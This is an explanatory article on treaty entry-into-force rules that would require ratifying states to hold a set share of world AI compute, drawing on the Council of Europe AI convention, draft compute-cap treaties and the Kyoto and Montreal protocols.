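# Compute-weighted ratification thresholds for an international AI agreement

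## What would a compute-weighted threshold be?

A multilateral treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, which happens once certain conditions, usually set by the treaty itself, are met. A compute-weighted threshold would be one such condition for a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). It would require the ratifying states to hold, together, at least a set share of the world's AI compute, meaning the processing capacity of chips suited to training or running AI models. A close variant would instead require them to host a set share of the frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the largest scale or highest capability of the day. Earlier treaties used similar conditions. Entry into force depended on a share of carbon dioxide emissions for the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and on a share of the consumption of the chemicals it controls for the Montreal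 Protocol on the ozone layer.

### From adoption to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general law on making treaties. Negotiating states first adopt the text, which requires the consent of all the states that drew it up or, at an international conference, a vote of two thirds of those present, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not by itself bind states to the treaty.

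States then sign the treaty. If the treaty makes signature subject to ratification, a state that signs is not yet bound by its terms. The state's only duty is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join.

Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, according to the United Nations handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003). Some governments call the same act acceptance or approval, and a state that never signed can usually join by accession. All of these have the same legal effect, so "ratification" here covers them all. Signing does not guarantee ratification. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998 but has not ratified it, according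 to the United Nations register of the treaty.

A state completes ratification internationally by delivering a document, its instrument of ratification, to the depositary, which is the state or organisation that receives ratifications and announces when the conditions for entry into force are met. A vote in the national parliament is not enough. The Secretary-General of the United Nations is the depositary for more than 500 treaties, and his practice is to count a ratification from the date of deposit.

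Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that it provides or that the negotiating states agree. If there is no such provision or agreement, it enters into force only when all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. One reluctant state in a conference of a hundred could then hold up the other ninety-nine, so drafters write their own condition instead. The United Nations handbook reported in 2003 that the default rule had never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve.

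A clause on entry into force has to operate before the treaty is in force. Under Article 24(4), such clauses, and those on the depositary's functions, therefore apply from the moment the treaty is adopted. Any rule on how to weigh states would also apply from then.

Most treaties add a waiting period of thirty days to twelve months after the last necessary deposit, which leaves time for domestic legislation and for the depositary to notify everyone. The Vienna Convention, for example, required 35 ratifications and then a thirty-day wait. It opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

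A treaty that enters into force binds only the states that have ratified it, and it creates no obligations for other states without their consent. This is a problem because a treaty can gather dozens of ratifications and enter into force without including any of the states whose conduct it was meant to change.

### Three kinds of condition

The most common condition for a treaty to enter into force is that a set number of states ratify it. A 1956 convention on slavery needed only two ratifications, but the number is more often substantial, such as the forty for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control or the sixty for the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court. A count is easy to administer, and a high one is evidence of broad support. But it gives every ratification equal weight, which works poorly when a few states account for most of the activity the treaty regulates.

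Drafters can instead name the states that must ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names forty-four, and any one of them can keep it from entering into force by not ratifying.

A weighted threshold requires that the ratifying states together hold at least a set share of some quantity. Commodity agreements have used such thresholds for decades, and the United Nations handbook reproduces several of their clauses. The International Copper Study Group required states with at least 80% of trade in copper, and the equivalent body for jute required 60%. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 required both at least five exporting countries with 80% of listed exports and importing countries with 60% of imports. This was meant to balance sellers and buyers, with the major ones on each side represented. The quantity need not be a physical good. A 1984 protocol on air pollution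 in Europe required nineteen ratifications from states or organisations whose combined rates of contribution to the United Nations budget exceeded 40%.

A treaty can combine these kinds of threshold. Some maritime labour conventions require a certain number of ratifications from listed states, some of which must have merchant fleets of at least a given tonnage, according to ITCILO's *Final provisions of Conventions*, a guide from the training centre of the International Labour Organization.

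The handbook argues that such extra conditions are useful because they bring in from the outset the states with large interests in the subject, the main funders, and those whose cooperation is crucial to making the treaty work. It adds that they normally delay entry into force. Both effects occur because the treaty has to wait for particular states.

### The rule as a formula

Let *R* be the set of states that have ratified, and let each state *i* have a weight *w*ᵢ, its share of the counted quantity. The weights of all states add up to 1. The conditions for entry into force are met on the first day when

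$$|R| \ge n \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i \in R} w_i \ge q$$

The threshold is met on the first day that at least *n* states have ratified the agreement and their weights add up to at least *q*, the quota. Any waiting period runs from that day.

The other two conditions are special cases. Setting *q* to zero gives a plain count. Setting *q* to 1, with a weight of 1/44 for each of forty-four named states and zero for all others, gives the test-ban rule. The choice among the three is therefore mainly about how much weight to give each state.

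Suppose that five states hold all the world's compute: A has 50%, B 20%, C 15%, D 10% and E 5%. The treaty needs ratification by at least three states that together hold at least 70% of the compute, and the smaller states ratify first.

| Ratifying state | Its weight | States so far | Combined weight | Conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5% | 1 | 5% | No |
| D | 10% | 2 | 15% | No |
| C | 15% | 3 | 30% | Count only |
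| B | 20% | 4 | 50% | Count only |
| A | 50% | 5 | 100% | Both |

Under a plain count of three, this treaty would have taken effect when C ratified, with 70% of the compute still outside it. Under the weighted rule, it cannot take effect until A ratifies, whatever the order of ratification, because the other four states together hold only 50% of the compute. A is a blocking state because its weight exceeds 1 − *q*, here 30%, so the others cannot reach the quota without it.

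If A ratifies first and B second, B's ratification brings the total to exactly 70%. B is therefore the pivotal state, the one whose ratification brings the total up to the quota. The treaty still does not take effect, because only two states have ratified. E, with only 5%, can then meet the remaining condition by ratifying third. Keeping *n* in the rule stops two states with large shares of compute from putting a supposedly global treaty into effect by themselves.

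The exact wording can also matter. If B and D both stay out, A, C and E hold exactly 70%, so the treaty enters into force if the clause requires "at least 70%" but not if it requires "more than 70%". Drafters have used both forms, with "at least" in the copper clause and a total that "exceeds" 40% in the air pollution protocol.

### Compute as a quantity

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, the process that produces an AI model. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it can perform *per second*. The two measures are easy to confuse because their abbreviations look alike. The difference is like that between a power station's capacity and the amount of electricity a factory has used.

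Chips come in many models, so analysts convert them to a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, meaning that each number takes up 16 binary digits. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI, converts at 8-bit precision instead. For example, a Google TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch finds that the choice of precision usually makes little difference, because most chips speed up in proportion as the numbers get shorter. It also cautions that these figures are paper specifications and that actual performance can differ.

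*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount. If chips run at half their peak speed, as the paper assumes when it estimates the cost of training runs, one H100 performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A thousand H100s would then take a little over three weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and sixteen would take about four years.

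The world's stock is far larger than either figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the data to January 2026. If all those chips could work on one job, which they cannot, they would finish the 10²⁴ run in just over two minutes.

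A treaty might use "compute" to mean either the stock of chips that exists at a given date or the computation used in a particular run. These measures may identify different states, because a state may host enormous data centres that mostly run finished models for customers, and a developer may train its models on chips that belong to someone else. OpenAI's compute comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These arrangements can change quickly. For example, SpaceX has begun to rent out part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

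A country's stock of chips seems a more practical starting point for the weight than its total training compute. Each chip has a location on a given day, and chip sales leave records. Data on training compute are patchier, and Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some of the notable models.

### Why compute might serve as a weight

A good weight should track what the treaty governs, and outsiders should be able to measure it. Compute plausibly meets both criteria. Scher and colleagues argue that limits on AI training are practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development needs thousands of them, and few firms make up the supply chain. Their argument concerns verifying a treaty already in force, but the same features would help anyone trying to work out each state's share beforehand.

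The largest installations are also hard to overlook. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households.

Few states hold much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A count of ratifications would miss this almost entirely, since a hundred states could ratify and together hold less compute than either country.

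A weakness of compute weights, though, is that they measure which states can do the most, which is not quite the same as which can do harm. Developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a state with a modest share of the world's chips could still train a model that worries everyone else.

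### Four choices

Anyone drafting such a rule must first decide what to count, because the choice can change a country's weight. Epoch AI put China's share at 15% in May 2025, measured by the performance of GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips) on Chinese territory. China's share is about 10% measured by where chips have ended up since 2022, and just over 5% measured by what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. These estimates also differ in date and coverage, so the definition alone does not explain the gaps.

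Someone must then certify the compute figures. Under the Vienna Convention, the depositary tells states when the required *number* of ratifications has been reached, and must refer any dispute about its performance to the other states. Its duties do not include estimating how many chips each state has. The copper and jute clauses avoided this problem by listing each state's trade share in an annex, so the depositary only had to add up the shares. There are no agreed statistics of that kind for compute yet. For most chips, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval in Epoch AI's sales data is about twice the lower end.

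The figures also need a reference date to fix the weights. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the performance of AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, a sixteenfold increase over three years, and treaties often take longer than that to enter into force. The shares have also shifted because compute has not grown at the same pace everywhere. Epoch AI finds that the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time.

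Finally, the quota sets how much compute may remain outside the treaty when it takes effect and how many states can prevent it from taking effect. In the five-state example, lowering the quota from 70% to 50% would let B, C, D and E bring the treaty into force without A, leaving half of all compute outside it. Raising the quota to 85% would give B a veto as well as A.

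## Do any AI agreements or drafts contain such a rule?

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and a 2023 draft treaty to cap the size of training runs would both enter into force after a set number of ratifications, however much compute the ratifying states hold. Under a rule that only counts ratifications, an AI treaty can easily enter into force without the states that train frontier models. Several drafts do mention compute, but they use it to define which models the treaty regulates. Some other proposal could still contain a compute-weighted clause.

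### Rules that count ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Five states, including at least three Council members, must ratify the convention before it can take effect, according to *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, a notice in the European law journal eucrim. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification, according to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* by the auditing firm BABL AI. BABL AI refers to five *signatories*, a word that would include the EU.

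The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Its ratification counts toward the five required, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. The convention therefore needed four more ratifications, at least three from members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an official register page, lists 21 signatories and only one ratification, the EU's. Its latest entry is Albania's signature on 15 June 2026. Even if four members had ratified on 16 June, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 October.

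Andorra, Liechtenstein, Montenegro and San Marino are member states that have signed the convention. If those four ratified it, it would enter into force without the United States, the United Kingdom or Japan, which have also signed. If the next four ratifications came instead from the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, the convention would not enter into force, because none of them is a member state. Epoch AI estimates that the United States alone has about 72% of the world's AI compute.

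The rules on joining would also conflict with a weighted threshold. Eleven non-member states, including the United States and Japan but not China, helped draw up the convention and may join in the same way as members. Any other state needs a formal invitation, according to a Council of Europe note, and the article on invitations applies only after the convention enters into force. China could not join before then, so a threshold that depended on its compute could never be met.

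The convention does not take compute into account, which is unsurprising because it is meant to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a government can violate those with very few chips. It also leaves its parties some choice in how they deal with private companies, which do most frontier development. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures". So even if the United States ratified, it would be unclear what duties American developers would have.

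Who ratifies matters much more for a treaty that caps training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that would initially prohibit developing, possessing or using any AI system, civilian or military, that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. DeepSeek-R1 is over that limit, so parties would have to give up models that people already use.

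This treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. In the formula for entry into force, *n* is 2 and *q* is zero. Miotti gives no reason for choosing two.

An advantage of such a low number is that two willing states could bring the treaty into force while others were still deciding. This would start a hotline between leaders, yearly conferences to review the thresholds, and negotiations on an agency to verify compliance. Each later state would become a party thirty days after depositing its ratification. But much of the treaty would mean little to two states where nobody trains large models. For example, each party must test its plans for detecting and halting a dangerous training run.

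The low number is more of a problem for a state with frontier developers. Suppose Iceland ratified first and the United States second. Sixty days later, the United States would have to ban its own leading models, while China would remain free to build and use similar ones. To withdraw, the United States would have to declare that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests and then wait six months. A government that foresaw this would probably wait for its main rival to ratify first, and the rival would have the same reason to wait.

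*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023. One reason researchers give for wanting international agreements is that competition could otherwise lead states to neglect safety. A treaty that restrains only one competitor leaves that pressure in place.

A compute-weighted threshold would solve part of this problem. States other than the United States hold only about 28% of the world's compute, so under a 50% quota they could not bring the treaty into force without the United States. But the United States would not have the same assurance that China had joined, because ratification by the United States and Iceland alone would meet a quota of 50% or even 70%. China holds only about 10%, so its ratification would be necessary only if the quota exceeded roughly 90%.

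Miotti's draft would also require each party to report the amount and location of its large concentrations of AI chips. Those reports would be a natural basis for calculating weights, but parties would have to report only once the treaty was in force. A weighted ratification clause would need figures from another source, because the weights would help determine whether the treaty enters into force.

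### What compute does in the drafts

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. They include the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (a 2023 blueprint associated with the researcher Tolga Bilge) and proposals from Robert Trager and colleagues and from the campaign group PauseAI. The thresholds differ by several orders of magnitude.

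| Proposal | Training compute | What the treaty would require above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | National regulation and safeguards |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | 10²³ FLOP | Development only in a joint international laboratory |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibition |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Regulation |
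| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulation |

All these figures refer to the training of a single model. They do not determine how many states must ratify, or which ones. A treaty could combine any of them with a plain count of ratifying states, as Miotti's does, or with a weighted threshold.

Only some of the reasons for regulating by compute also apply to weighting by compute. According to Scholefield and colleagues, researchers favour training compute partly because outsiders can detect, measure and withhold it. This is also true of a state's stock of chips. Researchers also favour training compute because using more of it tends to produce a more capable model, and more capable models may pose more risk. This reason is weaker for a national total, since many of the chips may be running finished models.

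Training-compute thresholds are also easier to revise than ratification weights. Under Miotti's proposal, the parties would review their thresholds at least once a year to keep up with more efficient training. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument for doing so as often as every couple of months. Parties can make such changes once a treaty is in force. Before then there are no parties to meet, so any procedure for changing the weights would have to be in the text from the start.

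Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional" treaty, in which the condition determines when development must pause, not when the treaty enters into force. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes could then pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a treaty would still need the states that host the developers to join, since institutes elsewhere would have few frontier models to audit.

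A draft can also bring in the important states by building the agreement around them. The agreement Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 centres on a coalition led by the United States and China, which together have about 82% of the world's AI compute. A compute quota would add little if both founded the treaty, but it would matter if one of them hesitated and other states had to decide whether to go ahead.

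### Two groups of signatories

No such coalition exists yet. The United States has signed the Council of Europe convention, but China has not. China has promoted its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states signed an agreement to establish in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The full list of signatories, in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026), includes China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, the United Kingdom or any EU member state.

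Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the end of July, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Of the 37 states named in these two reports, only Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe convention.

China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The one-sentence decision, printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), gives no condition for entry into force. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He said the organisation was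 still in preparation.

Russia followed within two weeks. Its prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement and instructing the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. China is the depositary, so this notice is what makes Russia's acceptance count internationally.

It is unclear when the agreement takes effect. The business site Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November 2026 as the date when both the agreement and the Russian decree took effect, but it may have confused the two. If the agreement did enter into force that day, its condition for doing so was probably easy to meet, since China's legislature had approved it only twenty days before.

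Whatever the condition is, compute would be an odd basis for it. Even together, WAICO's signatories could not reach a compute quota above 28% without the United States, and waiting for the United States would defeat much of the organisation's purpose. TNW reports that analysts see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. The organisation also does not need American chips for the work it plans. According to Klerk.ru, it is meant to help countries exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint scientific and educational projects.

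If China, as depositary, had to determine each state's share of compute, it would be ruling on its own weight and that of its main rival. A weighted treaty would have to avoid this conflict of interest.

The United States and China, the two largest holders of compute, have so far wanted different things from AI diplomacy. At a United Nations dialogue in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap, open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to TNW. Neither argument amounts to support for a cap on training. The two governments were then preparing for their first official AI talks under President Donald Trump.

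## How did Kyoto and Montreal tie entry into force to emissions and consumption?

The Montreal Protocol entered into force in January 1989, a little over fifteen months after governments adopted it. By then, states with 83% of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls had ratified. The Kyoto Protocol had a lower threshold for entry into force but took more than seven years to meet it. After the United States refused to ratify, the other industrialised states could reach the threshold only if Russia ratified, which it did not do until late 2004.

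### Montreal: two thirds of world consumption

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Both damage the ozone layer. The protocol's entry-into-force clause, reproduced in *Article 16* by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), set a start date of 1 January 1989, subject to three conditions. At least eleven states or regional organisations had to ratify, and together they had to represent at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. The parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, also had to be in force. If states had not met all three conditions by 1 January, the protocol would take effect ninety days after they met the last one.

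The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 states (*n*) that together accounted for at least two thirds (*q*) of estimated global consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. It also set an earliest date for entry into force, 1 January 1989, so no state would have had obligations before then even if every state had ratified within a month.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A state that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 therefore consumes 70. Its exports count towards the consumption of the states that buy them, so imports and exports cancel out worldwide and the national shares add up to 100%. A clause based on production would have given all the weight to the states with chemical plants.

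For the protocol's annual limits, each party multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which measures the harm a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Article 16 does not mention this adjustment, and UNEP gave the world total in plain metric tonnes. A tonne of any controlled chemical therefore seems to have counted equally toward entry into force, although experts put the potential of one halon at six times that of CFC-11. This was crude, but it meant the ratification rule did not depend on an unsettled scientific question.

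The *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989) describes how UNEP made the estimates. By the end of 1988, seventy countries and the European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the EU, had reported their figures, and UNEP estimated the rest. In May and June 1988 it had sent its estimates to the governments that had not reported, and told them that it would treat the numbers as correct unless they objected by 30 August, so a government could not delay the calculation by staying silent. The world total came to about 1,140,000 tonnes.

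UNEP needed this procedure because the protocol required a state to supply its 1986 data only within three months of becoming a party, and there would be no parties until the threshold had been reached. In 1989 governments were still arguing about whether they had to report each chemical separately or only totals, and about how to protect commercial secrets. These questions did not have to be settled to apply the threshold, because it required only one figure per state.

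By the end of December 1988, 29 countries and the EEC had ratified, and UNEP put their share at 83%. This was 16 percentage points above the quota, so moderate errors in the estimates could not have changed the result. Relying on figures as uncertain as those for AI chips would be much safer with a margin that large than with one or two points.

The United States ratified in April 1988 and the Soviet Union in November, but at least twelve of the 29 countries ratified between 16 and 30 December. The required eleven countries had ratified by the end of October, and the parent treaty had been in force since September, so only the consumption condition could still have been unmet in December.

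### Counting a regional organisation once

The EEC and all twelve of its members had ratified by 30 December. Under Article 16(2) of the Montreal Protocol, a regional organisation's ratification does not count in addition to those of its member states, so the EEC and its members together made twelve ratifications, and their consumption was counted once. The Kyoto Protocol has the same rule in Article 25(4).

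The rule is less clear when the organisation ratifies before its members do, as the EU did with the Council of Europe's AI convention. A compute-weighted clause would have to specify whether the chips of all 27 members count once the EU alone has ratified, or whether each member's chips count only after that member ratifies. Otherwise the depositary might have to decide this when the total is close to the quota.

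### Why Montreal met its date

The protocol gave states a commercial reason to join. Within a year of its entry into force, every party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when they calculated their own consumption. If the state in the earlier example sold its 50 tonnes to a non-party, the consumption counted against its limit would rise from 70 tonnes to 120. Non-parties would therefore lose customers at once and probably suppliers later.

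These measures became more powerful as more states joined. An outside producer could have ignored them if only a few small states had been parties. With parties accounting for 83% of consumption, it would be shut out of most of the world market. The high quota and the trade measures reinforced each other, because the import bans could not begin until the treaty covered most of the market.

The trade measures explain why a state would join better than why it would do so by December 1988. A government that ratified a few months into 1989 would still have been a party before the import bans were due. The fixed date probably influenced the timing more, because it gave every parliament the same deadline. European states also had a reason to act together, since they could meet their consumption limits jointly only if the EEC and all its members were parties.

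The science was also becoming more worrying. In 1989 UNEP reported that the agreed measures might be too weak, based on findings by an expert group called the Ozone Trends Panel. Developing countries had easier terms and could delay the controls by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person. All of these factors encouraged ratification, so it is hard to tell how much the trade measures alone contributed. UNEP had hoped that the protocol would enter into force in 1988, but it did so on 1 January 1989.

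### Kyoto: two different denominators

Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol, which the United Nations register quotes, required ratification by at least 55 parties to the protocol's parent treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Annex I to that convention lists the industrialised countries, including Russia and other formerly communist states. The ratifying parties had to include Annex I countries that accounted for at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol would enter into force ninety days after both conditions were met.

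Kyoto's two thresholds, 55 parties and 55 percent of emissions, applied to different groups. Any party to the convention could count toward the 55 parties. There were 168 parties when the Kyoto conference opened, according to UNFCCC's *Rapport de la Conférence des Parties* (1998), and roughly a third of them had to ratify. Only Annex I parties could contribute to the emissions share, so ratification by China, India and Brazil counted only toward the number of parties.

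Weighting by Annex I emissions made some sense, because only industrialised countries took on emission targets. But the weights were a poor guide to countries' shares of world emissions. The United States had 36.1% of the Annex I total for 1990 but only 20% of world emissions in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). By 2005, the year the protocol took effect, China emitted 19% of the world total and the United States 18%, according to a later edition of that report. The world figures cover greenhouse gases more broadly than the Annex I figure, so the comparison is rough. The Paris Agreement of 2015 used a share of world emissions instead.

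### The table and the states it left out

The weights come from a table attached to the report of the Kyoto conference, published by the convention's secretariat (UNFCCC). The table lists each country's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 and its percentage of the total, 13.7 billion tonnes. It is not part of the treaty, according to the official booklet, UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*. Governments had reported the emissions figures themselves, and the secretariat included some updates that they gave to visiting review teams (UNFCCC 1997).

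According to a note below it, the table covers only the 34 Annex I parties that had submitted their first national reports by 11 December 1997, the day the conference adopted the protocol. Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine are missing from the table, although they had emission targets under the protocol, listed in Centre for International Law's *Annex B* (1997). They therefore had no weight, and their ratifications could count towards the 55 parties but not towards the 55%. The European Community also had a target but no line in the table, because its emissions were those of its members.

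Because of the cut-off, no state could change the weights by reporting later. Croatia had still not submitted a report in 2000, according to UNFCCC (2000), so a table left open to later reports would have stayed unsettled for years. But omitting a state shrinks the total and raises every other state's share. UNEP had avoided this at Montreal by estimating the missing figures.

The most important omission was Ukraine. Its base-year emissions of all greenhouse gases were 921 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to UNFCCC data. Treating all of that as carbon dioxide, which overstates Ukraine's share, would have given it about 6% of the enlarged total, more than the United Kingdom. Ukraine ratified in April 2004, but even with its emissions counted this way, the states that ratified before Russia would have had about 48%, so the omission did not create Russia's power to block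 the treaty.

The table also leaves out emissions and removals from land use and forestry, because countries had reported them differently. It counts only carbon dioxide, although the targets covered six gases. The drafters seem to have chosen a measure with usable figures over one that matched the treaty's obligations exactly.

### The arithmetic after the American refusal

With a quota of 55%, a state needed more than 45% of emissions to block the protocol by itself, and no state had that much in 1997. But once the United States refused, at most 63.9% remained, so further refusals totaling more than 8.9 percentage points would block the protocol. The table below shows the largest total still possible if one more state stayed out. The last column also removes Australia, which had 2.1% and did not ratify until December 2007.

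| State | Its share | Total without it and the United States | Total without Australia as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 17.4% | 46.5% | 44.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% | 55.3% | 53.2% |
| Germany | 7.4% | 56.5% | 54.4% |
| United Kingdom | 4.3% | 59.6% | 57.5% |

Without the United States, Russia could block the Kyoto Protocol whatever the other states did. Japan could not block it alone if all the others ratified, because the remaining states would still have exceeded the quota by about 47 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Denmark emitted more than that in 1990, so Japan and Denmark together could have stopped the treaty.

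Once Australia stayed out as well as the United States, the treaty could lose only another 6.8 percentage points of emissions and still enter into force, so either Japan or Germany could have blocked it alone. A list of blocking states drawn up when a treaty is adopted can therefore be too short, because each refusal may give more states the power to block.

The level of the quota also mattered. A quota of 64% instead of 55% would have given the United States a veto. If it had been 44%, the states that ratified before Russia would have been enough to bring the protocol into force.

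### From the American refusal to entry into force

American opposition was predictable. The Senate had voted unanimously against any agreement that lacked binding targets for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol*. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush withdrew support in 2001.

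Almost no industrialised country had ratified by then. The table below shows the emissions total as they ratified, using ratification dates from the United Nations register and emissions from the Kyoto table.

| Date | Ratification | Combined share of Annex I emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2001 | Romania | 1.2% |
| 23 May 2002 | Iceland | 2.5% |
| 31 May 2002 | The EU's fifteen members and Slovakia, a day after Norway | 27.4% |
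| 4 June 2002 | Japan | 36.0% |
| End of 2002 | Canada, Poland and several smaller states | 44.1% |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 61.8% |

Iceland was the 55th party, so its ratification met the condition on numbers. With no other condition, the Kyoto Protocol would have entered into force in August 2002 even if the only industrialised parties had been Romania, the Czech Republic and Iceland, with 2.5% of the group's emissions.

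Supporters had hoped to have the protocol in force by the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, in August and September 2002, but they missed that date by a wide margin. From the end of 2002 until Russia ratified, only Switzerland added to the share of emissions required for entry into force, by just 0.3 percentage points. More developing countries joined in the meantime, but they could not add to that share.

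States that ratified the Kyoto Protocol were not bound by their targets until it entered into force. Australia had proposed letting states apply the protocol provisionally before then, but negotiators dropped the idea, according to a UNFCCC history of the text. The EU and Japan could therefore ratify without risking having to cut emissions under a treaty that only they and a few small states had joined. They could still be bound without the United States, however, because the threshold for entry into force could be met without it.

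Russia was the pivotal state for the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force. It handed over its ratification in November 2004. The protocol entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005, with 128 parties, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*.

### What Russia gained

Russia's target was to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, which was easy because its economy had shrunk so much after the end of the Soviet Union. Emissions in the formerly communist Annex I countries as a group fell by 41.4% between 1990 and 2009, according to UNFCCC (2011). The protocol also created emissions trading, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported from Kyoto, so Russia could expect to sell unused allowances.

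Russia's base-year emissions were about 3.3 billion tonnes across all the gases. If they fell by the same proportion as the group's, Russia would have had about 1.4 billion tonnes of spare allowances a year, more than Japan's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This is only an illustration, since Russia's emissions may have changed differently from the group's and the figures run to 2009, well after Russia ratified.

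Russia may not have gained much of this by bargaining over ratification. Its target dates from 1997, before the American refusal to ratify made Russia's ratification indispensable. That refusal also removed what might have been the largest buyer of Russia's allowances. Russia's threat to stay out was real, but Russia stood to lose from carrying it out, because it could not sell anything under the protocol unless the protocol entered into force.

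Other benefits look more like concessions. Negotiators at Marrakesh in November 2001 increased the credit that Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004, six months before Russia ratified, the EU agreed with Russia on terms for its joining the World Trade Organization. The timing fits a bargain, but both sides also had commercial reasons to settle, and Russia did not join until 2012. Being indispensable probably helped Russia get better terms, but it is much less clear how much it helped.

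Russia's weight was also based on its 1990 emissions, so the economic collapse that left it with spare allowances did not reduce that weight. The state with the most power to block the treaty therefore had to do very little to comply with it.

### Large absentees and later compliance

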